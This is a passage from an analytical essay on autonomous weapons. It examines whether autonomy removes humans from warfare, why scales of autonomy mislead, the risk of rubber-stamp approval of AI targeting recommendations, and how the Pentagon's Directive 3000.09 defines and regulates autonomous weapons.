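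The four are not a representative sample, though, because three are mainly defensive and all are old. Armed forces can also combine the kinds of removal. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts for radars, has nobody on board, can fly far from the people who launched it, and attacks a radar that none of them picked. An army that relied on such weapons for most of its attacks would have removed people in three of the four senses. Only command and responsibility would be left, and judging by the table, these are very hard to remove. Some writers find that reassuring, while others think it shows that the test is too easy to pass.

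### The decision to use the weapon

People who deny that autonomy removes humans usually argue that a person always decides to use the weapon. Horowitz and Kahn make this argument more carefully by dividing a military operation into three stages of decision. Leaders first decide to start the operation. Commanders and their staff then decide which targets to attack through a targeting process, sometimes using software that recommends targets. Finally, operators use particular weapons against those targets. Any autonomy in a weapon concerns the third stage, and by then people have made many of the decisions that determine whom the war harms.

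Other writers base their reply on law and the chain of command. NSCAI, a commission that Congress set up to study AI and national security, judged that armed forces can lawfully use properly designed and tested autonomous weapons as long as a human commander or operator authorises their use. A commentary in Global Security Review cites US Army doctrine, under which commanders remain the final authority for approving targeting and the level of risk. It argues that machines may help detect targets but "do not inherit command responsibility".

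The three stages fit a planned bombing raid better than a defensive weapon. A Patriot crew can't know in advance which missiles the enemy will fire. The staff can only decide beforehand what sort of object the battery should treat as a threat, so they must leave more of the decision until the moment of firing, when people have the least time. The same is true of any weapon that people send to find targets they don't yet know about.

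Roff accepts the factual part of the reply. She cites what the British Ministry of Defence calls the Empty Hangar Problem, in which someone walks into a hangar one morning and finds that the autonomous aircraft has gone off to war by itself. "That's just not going to happen," she told Conn, because it will always be humans who decide to use these systems. But she thinks the idea of keeping a human "in the loop" is "hindering our ability to think about what's wrong with autonomous systems". Conn paraphrases her as saying that thinking about humans in some loop pushes any difficulties with autonomy aside.

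She has a point, and it also counts against General Breedlove's claim that no weapon is truly autonomous. People decide to use every weapon, so we can't use that decision to distinguish a Harpy from a rifle. Heyns had similarly written that humans would stay in a "wider loop", in which they program the goals and decide when to activate the weapon, but he still classed such weapons as having no human in the loop.

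Roff bases her own view on the commander's duties. A commander must, "in each attack", take precautions against harming civilians and judge whether the expected harm is proportionate. "You can't offload your moral obligation to a non-moral agent," she says. The obligation therefore stays with the commander whatever the machine does, but the commander may not be able to fulfil it. A commander who launches a weapon at a known target can look at the surroundings first. If the weapon will search for hours and strike something unspecified, the commander has to judge attacks whose circumstances do not exist yet.

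How much that matters depends partly on how long the weapon is in the air. Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile. Both destroy radars, but a pilot fires the HARM at a particular one. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes at most, so the pilot's knowledge is unlikely to go far out of date. The Harpy can fly for at least 2.7 hours. A radar that stood in an empty field at launch could have a column of refugees beside it by the time the Harpy arrives.

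Responsibility can mean being answerable for an attack afterwards or being in a position to judge it beforehand. People remain answerable for autonomous weapons because law and military rank make them so. But a commander may no longer be in a position to judge an attack beforehand and still be answerable for everything that happens. Those who reply that a human always decides to deploy the weapon show only that someone is answerable afterwards.

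### Fewer soldiers

Some armed forces do plan to have fewer people and more machines. In 2014 General Robert Cone, who ran the US Army's training and doctrine, suggested that robots could replace a quarter of American troops by 2030. General Sir Nick Carter, the head of the British armed forces, made a similar forecast for Britain in 2020. In the 2025 article *Ghost in the Machine*, Ferguson collects these predictions and argues that personnel cuts are turning them into "self-fulfilling prophecies".

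By his figures, the United States had 1.28 million people on active duty in 2024, the smallest number since 1940 and about as many as its army alone had in 1955. Between 2000 and early 2024 the British Army shrank from 109,600 soldiers to 76,950, and the Royal Air Force from 54,600 people to 31,940. Spending has not fallen with personnel. The Pentagon's budget request for 2025 included $310 billion, nearly 40 per cent of the total, for developing and buying weapons and equipment. That is more than the whole American defence budget 25 years earlier.

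Ferguson does not think machines will make soldiers unnecessary. He calls it an "untested assumption" that smaller armies with more machines can fight a major conventional war, and he expects a war for survival between evenly matched powers to require large numbers of people. He compares the situation to the 1950s, when the Eisenhower administration relied on nuclear weapons to make up for a smaller army and then found them useless in small wars. He also cites the war in Ukraine, where Russia was training thousands of drone operators while struggling to conscript enough soldiers. He does not consider uncrewed weapons futile, but he thinks governments should be much more careful about using them to justify cuts.

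The evidence that machines caused the cuts is weaker than the evidence that the cuts happened. Ferguson reports that the US armed forces missed their 2023 recruiting goals by a combined 41,000 people, partly because of poor living conditions for military families. The Army met its 2024 goal only after lowering it from 65,000 to 55,000. A force that cannot find enough recruits will shrink whether or not it buys drones. Most of his argument is also about "unmanned" systems in general, many of which need a pilot and a maintenance crew. Some of the forecasts have also failed. In 2017, the British intelligence analyst John Bassett predicted that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025.

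Still, he points out that talk of autonomy could help to remove people even if the machines disappoint. A finance ministry can cut soldiers' posts because of what robots may do in ten years' time, and experienced people take a long time to replace. Ministers and generals would then have removed the soldiers by choice, since they could have bought the same machines without cutting the posts.

Software that helps plan attacks may reduce the number of people more directly than any weapon. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a demonstration by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps in which a team of 20 used the Maven Smart System, a program that grew out of Project Maven, to do targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. CSET does not say that the Army abolished the other posts. But if 20 people approve as many targets as 2,000 once prepared, each person has far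 more to check.

### When approval is too fast to be a check

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on this problem. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, which both want strict limits on military AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves them less time to intervene. Critics were concerned about software that recommends targets to people as well as weapons that select and engage targets.

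In March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, the US commander Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a post that CSET quotes. He added that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, told senators that "humans make decisions" and that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to NBC Palm Springs' *Pentagon Struggles with AI Limits as Iran War Intensifies* (2026). These statements describe practice, but US policy has no general requirement for a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

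A coalition of civil society groups views the same campaign very differently. In June 2026 it said that AI tools for generating targets had enabled strikes on nearly 2,000 targets in Iran within 48 hours, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). The coalition argued that keeping a human in the loop does not prevent the lethal results of such speed and may become a way of "rubber-stamping" them.

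Striking 2,000 targets in 48 hours averages one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long people spent on each target, because many teams would have worked at once and staff may have studied some targets for months or years beforehand. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that before Maven people had worked with eight or nine separate systems and were "literally moving detections left and right" between them, KTVZ reported. If the software mainly saves this clerical labour, reviewers could work faster and still have as much time to think about each target as before, or more. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* allows for this possibility "in a perfect world", but also describes AI as moving elements of judgment deeper into the system without replacing human decisions outright.

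Approval could become a formality if an analyst accepts the software's recommendations without making a decision about any of them. Suppose the analyst receives 60 recommendations an hour, each with a location, an image and a confidence score. A minute is long enough to see that the image shows a truck, but not to find out who is in the house next door, unless somebody else has already checked. If the software has been right all night, the analyst has less and less reason to question it, and rejecting a recommendation means explaining the delay to a superior.

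The sources give reasons to take this possibility seriously, though none measures how often it happens. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) lists over-reliance on the machine, anchoring (giving too much weight to the first answer one sees) and the gradual loss of operators' skills as well-documented risks. It criticizes current tests of AI models because they miss these risks and reveal little about how people behave under time pressure in a military hierarchy. Heyns had raised the same difficulty with weapons that a human merely supervises. He wrote that humans are "de facto out of the loop" when a machine acts in nanoseconds on information that its supervisor cannot see.

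Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) asks governments to ensure that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated", and to keep the speed and scale of military systems within what their users can mentally handle. A 2026 letter to Congress published by Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly demands that an operator approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Armed forces could in principle measure whether they meet both demands by recording how long reviewers spend on each target, what they see besides the software's output, and how often they reject a target. If a reviewer never rejects one, the software might be excellent or the reviewer might have stopped checking.

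As Horowitz and Kahn stress, these systems are not autonomous weapons, because people decide whether to act on their recommendations. David Deptula, the retired general who objected to the word "drone", told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether AI supports the kill chain or controls it. When people approve recommendations hurriedly, it is hard to tell which of these a system is doing. The software cannot fire the weapon, and a human is formally between the two, but its recommendation may still determine what the weapon hits. For this reason, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation rejects "decision support" as a defence and calls it dangerously misleading to say that a human remains responsible.

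People can therefore lose the choice of target in practice without anyone deploying an autonomous weapon. Slower approval would restore that choice but would not guarantee a better one. Ferguson calls it a "puzzling leap of faith" to assume that war becomes ethical if humans stay in the loop, and he points out that humans decided to firebomb Tokyo. The argument about autonomy concerns only whether people make the decisions, which is a separate question from whether they decide well.

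### Which inference fails and which survives

Autonomy does not imply warfare without humans. A machine that carries out a delegated task does not govern itself as a person does, and armed forces can let it choose targets and still keep its crew on the battlefield, maintain their numbers and hold a commander answerable for the result. To that extent, some generals are right to be irritated by the public picture of robots fighting by themselves.

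A narrower inference survives:

1. A weapon that is autonomous in selecting targets engages some that no person has individually chosen.
2. A person who has not chosen a target cannot weigh the circumstances of that particular attack before the weapon commits to it, except by watching closely enough to stop it in time.
3. So, where nobody can watch and intervene in time, human control over that attack consists of the limits that people set beforehand.

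Those limits can be tight. A Phalanx fires from a known ship at fast objects coming towards it, and a minefield covers a patch of sea its owner has marked on a chart. The limits loosen as a weapon searches for longer, covers more ground or attacks a wider class of targets, especially where civilians live. An officer who says that a human is always involved has not yet answered someone who worries about this. A useful reply would name the function the machine performs, the limits on it, and what the person in charge can know and do before it strikes.

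## Why scales of autonomy mislead

Engineers and armed forces have often used a number to describe a machine's autonomy, instead of taking several sentences to explain which function it performs, within what limits, and what a person can still do about it. Their scales run from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Anyone who pictures autonomy this way will see each new automatic function as another step towards removing people.

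### Ten levels, then four

The best-known scale began with undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control the arms and sensors of vehicles far below the surface. They described ten ways for a person and a computer to divide a job:

1. The person does the whole job, up to the point of giving it to the computer to carry out.
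2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person may ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
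8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if it judges that the person should know.
10. The computer judges whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

The person is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6 and out of it from level 7. The last four levels differ mainly in what the machine tells the person afterwards. An engineer could move a machine from level 7 to level 8 by reprogramming it to report only when asked, without changing anything else it does. So the numbers don't measure a single quantity, although they appear to.

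Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that the level descriptions "have been taken more seriously than were expected", according to Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist writing for STS Roundtable, a network of people who study technology at work. In the same year Sheridan and two colleagues, Parasuraman and Wickens, divided automated work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Software that recognises targets in video, for example, might do nearly all of the first two stages and leave the other two to people. Shneiderman thinks that even this version still implies that full automation is the goal.

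The Pentagon printed a shorter scale in its *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036*, a plan for developing vehicles with nobody on board.

| Level | Name | What the person does | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human operated | Makes all the decisions | At most, reports what its sensors detect |
| 2 | Human delegated | Switches individual functions on and off | Performs those functions by itself, such as controlling the engine |
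| 3 | Human supervised | Gives general permission or direction, and can also start actions | Starts actions in response to what it senses, within its current tasks |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | Sets the goals, and can change them or step in during an emergency, perhaps after a long delay | Turns the goals into tasks and performs them |

Even at level 4, the top of this scale, people set the goals. But the Pentagon also wrote that the aim of autonomy was to rely less on human operators and analysts. In its next roadmap, quoted in conference slides by Galdorisi (2021), it envisaged "gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision making". Readers of both documents could reasonably conclude that the Pentagon intended to move up the scale.

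The four-level scale also combines the machine's sophistication and the person's control over it, two things that Scharre keeps separate. A naval mine, for example, fits none of the levels. Nobody supervises it once it is armed, which rules out the first three, but it cannot turn goals into tasks, which rules out the fourth.

### The Defense Science Board's objections

In 2012 the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to abandon scales of autonomy. It had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and had seen the armed services, and even separate groups within one service, spend a lot of time and money on their own definitions. In the Board's view, most attempts to turn levels into development plans relied on popularised versions of Sheridan's work. Sheridan had supplied terms for describing what a person and a machine are doing at a given moment, but planners had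 treated them as milestones, each harder to build than the last.

The Board objected mainly that levels of autonomy direct attention to the computer, when the result depends on how the computer and its operator work together. A programme manager who has to reach level 3 will pay for the functions that define it. No level requires a screen that shows the operator what the aircraft is about to do, so the manager might not buy one. The Board warned that people do not trust a system without such tools, and that the services end up using extra staff to make up for what the system cannot do.

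The Board also objected that levels imply a fixed setting for a whole class of vehicles throughout a mission. A mission consists of many functions, some simultaneous. People and software can divide each one differently, and the division can change from minute to minute, so a system can be at several levels at once. This criticism is a little unfair to the roadmap, in which the Pentagon said that the level should adjust to the operator's workload during a mission. But if the level keeps changing, it describes the system at a given moment, as Sheridan had intended, and isn't much use as a milestone in a 25-year plan.

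The Board thought that scales also damaged autonomy's reputation. If commanders think of autonomy as a component that engineers keep adding to a machine, they may see themselves as competing with the computer. The Board wanted them to understand that no machine is fully autonomous, any more than a soldier or a sailor is. The comparison works for supervision, since even an experienced sergeant acts under orders, but not for responsibility, because a sergeant can refuse an unlawful order and can be punished for obeying one. The Board offered no measurements of how much scales had increased anyone's fears, and in one place it wrote only that the competing definitions "may be contributing" to them.

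### One flight, several levels

An imaginary flight by an armed, remotely piloted aircraft shows the difficulty. The crew starts the take-off sequence, and software flies the aircraft off the runway and along waypoints to a patrol area. When a target appears, the pilot steers by hand and the crew fires a missile. Soon afterwards, the link to the crew fails. The software waits for a set time, flies the aircraft home along a route the crew stored before take-off, and lands it. The table lists each phase's level on the Pentagon's scale, separately for flying and firing.

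| Phase | Who flies the aircraft | Level for flying | Level for firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Software, once the crew starts it | 2 | 1 |
| Journey to the patrol area | Software, following the crew's waypoints | 2 | 1 |
| Strike | The pilot, by hand | 1 | 1 |
| Return after the link fails | Software, with nobody able to step in | 4 | None, if the software has made the weapons safe |

The rating of 4 is debatable. Level 2 does not fit the return flight because no person switched the function on, and level 3 does not fit because nobody is supervising. That leaves level 4, "fully autonomous", for one of the simplest things the software does. Sheridan and Verplank's scale does not fit the flight either, because its upper levels depend on when the computer reports to the person, and no level covers a computer that would report but has lost its link.

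Any single number for this aircraft would mislead somebody. A reader given the highest, 4, might think the aircraft can attack by itself, while one given the lowest, 1, would not learn that nobody controls it on the way home. The most common number, 2, is wrong for both the strike and the return, and the average, 2.25, describes no part of the flight. Dividing the flight into shorter phases would not solve the problem, because several functions run at once. While the pilot steers by hand, software regulates the engine and manages the radio link.

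The Pentagon's *UAS Roadmap 2005* had already treated flying and firing as separate matters. It reported that some aircraft, such as the Global Hawk, could operate "completely autonomously" from take-off until they had finished rolling after landing. The Global Hawk is a surveillance aircraft, so its independence in flight gave it no power to attack. The roadmap separately discussed how to make weapons safe with no pilot in the cockpit to turn off the master arm switch. The Pentagon considered this harder than arming them remotely, particularly after a lost link, and wanted a common standard to replace each manufacturer's own software.

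### The Board's replacement

The Board proposed that designers examine a system from three angles: echelon, mission timeline and trade-offs. It offered this framework as a starting point for the Pentagon to refine.

An echelon is a level in the chain of command. *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012), a briefing by the two chairs of the Board's study, lists the functions of each echelon. The pilot and sensor operator handle steering, sensors, weapons, communications and faults in the vehicle. A section leader plans the mission, coordinates several vehicles and changes the plan when something fails. The mission commander and staff assess the wider situation and prepare for contingencies. People, computers or both can perform any of these functions.

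The Board found that most autonomy so far was in the vehicle, the lowest echelon. At higher echelons, staff still assigned dozens of aircraft and other platforms, each with several possible sensors and weapons, to dozens of targets largely by hand. A scale for vehicles would not cover software that took over this work, even though such software could affect whom an attack harms far more than an autopilot could.

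The mission timeline runs from planning before launch to landing. Before launch, software can plan routes, and people can specify which decisions they are delegating and within what limits. During the mission, software can follow the route and watch for signs that the plan no longer fits. At the end, it can sort the collected data, bring the vehicle home and land it. Developers had concentrated on the uneventful parts, such as following waypoints. The Board expected people and software to keep exchanging roles as circumstances changed. In the imaginary flight, control passes between them at least three times: after the crew starts the take-off, when the pilot takes over for the strike, and when the link fails.

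Autonomy involves trade-offs because it can improve one part of a system and damage another. The Board compared autonomy to a balloon that expands what a system can do, and listed five trade-offs that can pop it if designers ignore them.

| Trade-off | What autonomy can improve | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness: best performance or resilience | Precision in situations that designers understood | The system fails when something unexpected happens |
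| Plans: efficiency or thoroughness | Use of computing power | The system keeps to a plan that no longer fits |
| Impact: centralised or distributed action | Matching actions to the right echelon | Coordination becomes expensive |
| Perspectives: local or global view | Balance between detail and coverage | People receive too much data and decide more slowly |
| Responsibility: short-term or long-term goals | Trust, because the system handles risk according to people's priorities | Cooperation breaks down |

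The Board used the Predator as an example. Its extra data required 30 per cent more analysts, but only 5 per cent of that data reached soldiers on foot. The Board also estimated that letting the aircraft take off and land by itself could save 30 per cent of its operating costs. More autonomy would therefore reduce the work of flying the aircraft, while its data was increasing the work of analysis.

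On the imaginary flight, the stored route home may be clear at take-off but cross another aircraft's patrol area two hours later. Before launch, somebody has to decide whether the software may change the route and, if not, who will move the other aircraft. People can label the return "level 4" without considering either question.

The framework is less helpful to people who are worried mainly about killing. The briefing puts weapons in the same entry as sensors and doesn't mark them as more serious than radio management. Designers can use the framework to see where people and software meet, but it doesn't help lawyers work out which decisions people have to keep.

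### The seven deadly myths

A year later, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, extended the Board's criticism. They do not provide independent support for it, because one of the four, David Woods, had served on the Board's task force. They reject these seven beliefs:

1. Autonomy is one-dimensional.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for development plans.
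3. Autonomy is a "widget", a separate component.
4. Autonomous systems are autonomous.
5. Full autonomy makes collaboration with people unnecessary.
6. More autonomous machines simply replace or multiply human ability.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

Their argument against one-dimensional autonomy best explains why scales of autonomy mislead. They distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Early Mars rovers had more ability than freedom. Because a mistake could have such serious consequences, NASA did not fully trust them to act alone, and a large team of engineers directed them closely. A machine with more freedom than ability is dangerous because people have let it act in situations it cannot handle. A single scale could give both kinds of machine the same score.

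The distinction also helps answer whether autonomy removes people from war. Engineers can make a machine more self-sufficient, but people decide how much freedom to give it. Better software removes people from a decision only if somebody authorises it to act alone.

Bradshaw and colleagues add that it is not always clear which level is higher. One program might change an aircraft's route without asking permission, while another does something far more consequential, picking a target, but waits for approval. They also object that scales treat different kinds of work, such as reasoning, acting and cooperating, as interchangeable.

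Automation also creates new work for people. A household robot may do a lot by itself, but its owner has to set its goals and check its progress. Woods and a colleague had earlier proposed a "law of stretched systems", which holds that people use any improvement to demand more work at a faster pace. The Board's figures fit this law. Planners expected about 20 continuous drone patrols, but demand later rose to 85. However, the law does not rule out smaller crews, and Bradshaw and colleagues accept that minimising human involvement can make sense in some factory jobs.

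They are less persuasive when they call "autonomous system" a misnomer because nothing can perform competently in every situation. Few people who use the term mean that a system can do so. General Breedlove's claim that no weapon is truly autonomous had the same weakness. But their example of a thermostat, which works very well alone on one narrow task but would fail outdoors in Antarctica, shows why it is useful to name the task and the conditions when calling a system autonomous.

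### Where law and procurement need a threshold

Lawyers and buyers need more than a list of design questions, because a contract has to set conditions that a product either meets or fails, and a prohibition has to specify what it covers. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that after the Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, some people called for an executive order declaring that attacks with fully autonomous weapons violate the law of war. The drafters would have had to specify how much autonomy counts as "fully autonomous". In a paper for the Australian air force, Joyce (2025) called the lack of clear, internationally agreed frameworks a significant barrier to deploying lethal autonomous weapons.

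Some specialists defend levels. The Mitchell Institute, an air-power research centre, argued in *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022) that the Air Force needed a framework of autonomy levels for unmanned aircraft so that people would understand one another. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Penney, a researcher at the institute, thinks the car industry's scale is a good starting point. On that scale, the human is driving up to level 2 but not at levels 3 and 4. This boundary is useful because it tells the person in the driver's seat whether they have to supervise, and it works because the scale covers one function, driving. The institute's own framework also separates the functions an aircraft needs to fly from those it needs for its mission.

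Levels are useful in research for the same reason. *Level of automation effects on performance* (1999) compared several ways of dividing one task between a person and a computer. The researchers were interested in intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved and aware of what was happening. Scales for whole vehicles are harder to devise, and many already exist. Kumar, Derenick and colleagues (2024) proposed one for drones and admitted that it was "yet another level definition". They found the environment especially hard to specify, since a drone that can cross an empty field alone may be unable to cross a cluttered room.

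A poorly chosen threshold can prohibit the wrong thing. Suppose a government banned every military system at level 4 on the Pentagon's scale. The ban would apply to the aircraft flying home with its weapons safe, but not to a ship's gun at level 3, which can fire without human approval as long as a crew supervises it. The Pentagon avoided this mistake in its 2011 roadmap by applying the levels only to the decision to engage a target. It put its armed unmanned vehicles at level 1 for that decision, however much of the driving or flying the software did, and its supervised defences for ships and bases at level 3. Its policy on autonomous weapons likewise depends on who selects the target. Similarly, under a proposal described in Air & Space Forces Magazine, uncrewed aircraft accompanying fighters would fly and manoeuvre with varying independence, but a human would have to approve any use of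 weapons.

Asking "how autonomous is it?" instead of "is it autonomous?" makes sense for a single function, because control over a function comes in degrees. A crew with ten minutes to stop an attack, for example, has more control than a crew with three seconds. But people who ask this about a whole aircraft are still likely to want a single number.

An article in eVTOL News, a publication about electric aircraft, supports treating autonomy as a yes-or-no question, provided the question concerns one task. By its definition, no task is "partially" autonomous, and what people call partial autonomy is a mixture of supervised and unsupervised tasks. This rule would show an operator in charge of several drones which tasks needed attention. But under this rule, the crew with three seconds and the crew with ten minutes count as equally in control, since both are supervising.

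Whether a system counts as autonomous also depends on the definition, even for a single task. In 2012 the Board counted any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous. In its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), the Board, like Ilachinski, classed systems that follow fixed rules as automated and kept "autonomous" for those that work out their own courses of action. The return along a stored route is therefore autonomous by the 2012 definition and automated by the 2016 one, though nobody can contact the aircraft in either case.

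A buyer can avoid this dispute by leaving the word "autonomy" out of the contract and stating what the aircraft must do. A manufacturer would not know what to build from a requirement for "level 4 autonomy". The contract could instead require the aircraft to make its weapons safe after ten minutes without a link, return by an approved route and land. The manufacturer could build to that requirement, and a test team could check whether the aircraft met it.

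## How Pentagon policy defines an autonomous weapon

A government that wants special rules for autonomous weapons has to define them. The Pentagon did so in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), issued four months after the Defense Science Board's report. In January 2023 it replaced the directive with a longer version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, annotated the new text in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023).

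The Pentagon's directive classifies weapons by who selects the targets, sets a general standard for human judgment, and requires senior officials' approval for some autonomous weapons. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though many people think it does one or the other. The senator who questioned General Selva in 2017 believed that it required a human in the loop.

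### The three categories

| Category | Definition in US policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | Once activated, engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | A homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft |
| Autonomous weapon system | Once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | The Harpy, which searches for radars |
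| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | An autonomous weapon whose operator can halt an engagement before it does unacceptable damage | A Patriot battery in its wartime mode |

The directive's glossary defines operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, though readers can easily take them for the middle step on a three-step scale. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, presents the three categories as levels of autonomy. Under the glossary's definition, a Patriot battery in its wartime mode is an autonomous weapon system even while its crew watches the screen. The United States has therefore had autonomous weapons since the 1980s, which surprises people who use the term for something nobody has built yet.

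The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon to its target. The operator only has to decide which targets to attack. The Pentagon defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", which means deciding that the weapon should attack it. A drone that only labels a vehicle as a tank has therefore not selected it.

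An operator may select several targets at once if they form a "specific target group". The Pentagon's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. Just Security finds it unclear how broad such a group may be, and says the examples only suggest that "any armored vehicle" would be too vague. But the glossary excludes general classes of targets, and even a single model of tank or aircraft. An operator who tells a drone to attack a certain model of tank wherever it finds one has not selected a target under US policy, so the drone is an autonomous weapon.

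The directive also exempts unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities, munitions that an operator guides by hand, and mines, although the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons. Software that is not part of a weapon system is exempt too, so a program that recommends thousands of targets to human analysts needs no approval under this policy, however much the analysts rely on it.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

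The Pentagon requires that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define the phrase. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the circumstances in which the weapon is used.

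The sentence is weaker than a requirement for a human in the loop in two ways. First, it concerns design, so a weapon can meet it by giving people the opportunity to exercise judgment. Second, it concerns "the use of force" in general, so the judgment doesn't have to come right before each shot. A commander might exercise it hours earlier by deciding what a weapon may search for, where, and for how long.

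Other parts of the directive make the standard more specific. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The controls must show a trained operator what the weapon is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. The weapon must also complete its attacks within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. The directive required only a time limit until 2023, when the Pentagon added the area. This matters for weapons that search for targets, because their users know less about what is in a larger area.

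The people who authorise or operate a weapon have their own duty to act "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. People who use rifles have the same obligations. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) notes that the short directive uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times. He thinks the directive offers little help to a commander who has to decide whether to launch an autonomous weapon tonight.

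A flexible standard makes sense for weapons as different as a ship's gun and a radar-hunting drone. If a person had to approve every shot, the gun would be useless against a salvo of missiles. But the flexibility makes it hard for an outsider to show that anyone has broken the rule. If a weapon searched a valley for three hours and then struck a target nobody had seen, an official could argue that choosing the valley involved an appropriate level of judgment. A critic could not cite anything in the directive that proves otherwise.

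### Which weapons need senior approval

Most new autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval, each from three senior officials. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. In the second round, before troops receive it, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

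At the development stage, the officials check that the design permits human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon is fielded, they require test results showing, for instance, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

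Weapons of four kinds do not need this approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous ones
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles on operations
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack

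Autonomous weapons can be exempt from senior approval only if they target equipment. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets therefore always needs this approval, but the Pentagon does not rule out giving it. The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits such weapons.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. In the 2012 version of the directive, the waiver could not cover the legal review. The Pentagon dropped that exception in 2023, but another part of the new directive still requires the armed services to have lawyers review every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon they acquire.

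The 2023 directive also dropped a sentence from the 2012 version that required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle would not start choosing new targets if it lost the link to its operator. The 2023 definitions lead to nearly the same result, since a drone meant to pick its own targets when the enemy jams it has an autonomous mode and so needs senior approval. But designers now have to work this out from the definitions, and armed forces are most tempted to let a drone continue alone when it is being jammed.

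Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The Pentagon made the review easier to carry out by adding a flow chart that shows officials whether a weapon needs approval and a working group that advises them. The revision may have encouraged any programme managers who had been avoiding autonomous weapons because they didn't know how to get one approved.

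It is unclear how much the review has restrained anyone. As of 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the review, according to a report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023). When civil society groups asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. The review may have deterred people from proposing such weapons, or the ones they wanted may have been exempt or secret.

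American practice before the 2012 directive was sometimes permissive and sometimes cautious. Deveraux describes the Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s, which crews could fire towards an enemy ship beyond the horizon. On reaching the area, it switched on its radar, searched for a ship and attacked it with no further human involvement. The Navy never fired it at an enemy. Later, the Air Force and Army developed the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small munition that would search an area for ground targets. It passed its tests, but a former deputy secretary quoted by Deveraux says Pentagon leaders did not field it because they worried that it would hit the wrong things as it searched wider areas for longer.

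Just Security argues that a natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. That reading goes further than the text, which permits such weapons once the right officials have signed off. The article adds that the Pentagon has never directly said it isn't deploying them. It also mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis that might eventually qualify as such weapons.

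### What a weapon can do and what its users allow

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets, which depends on its engineering, but a semi-autonomous weapon as one that is "intended to" engage only targets an operator has selected, which depends on policy. A drone that can choose its own targets therefore fits both definitions if its owners always choose for it.

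Just Security discusses four weapons that show why this matters. The Pentagon's definitions do not bind the foreign forces that use these weapons, but they can still be used to classify each weapon.

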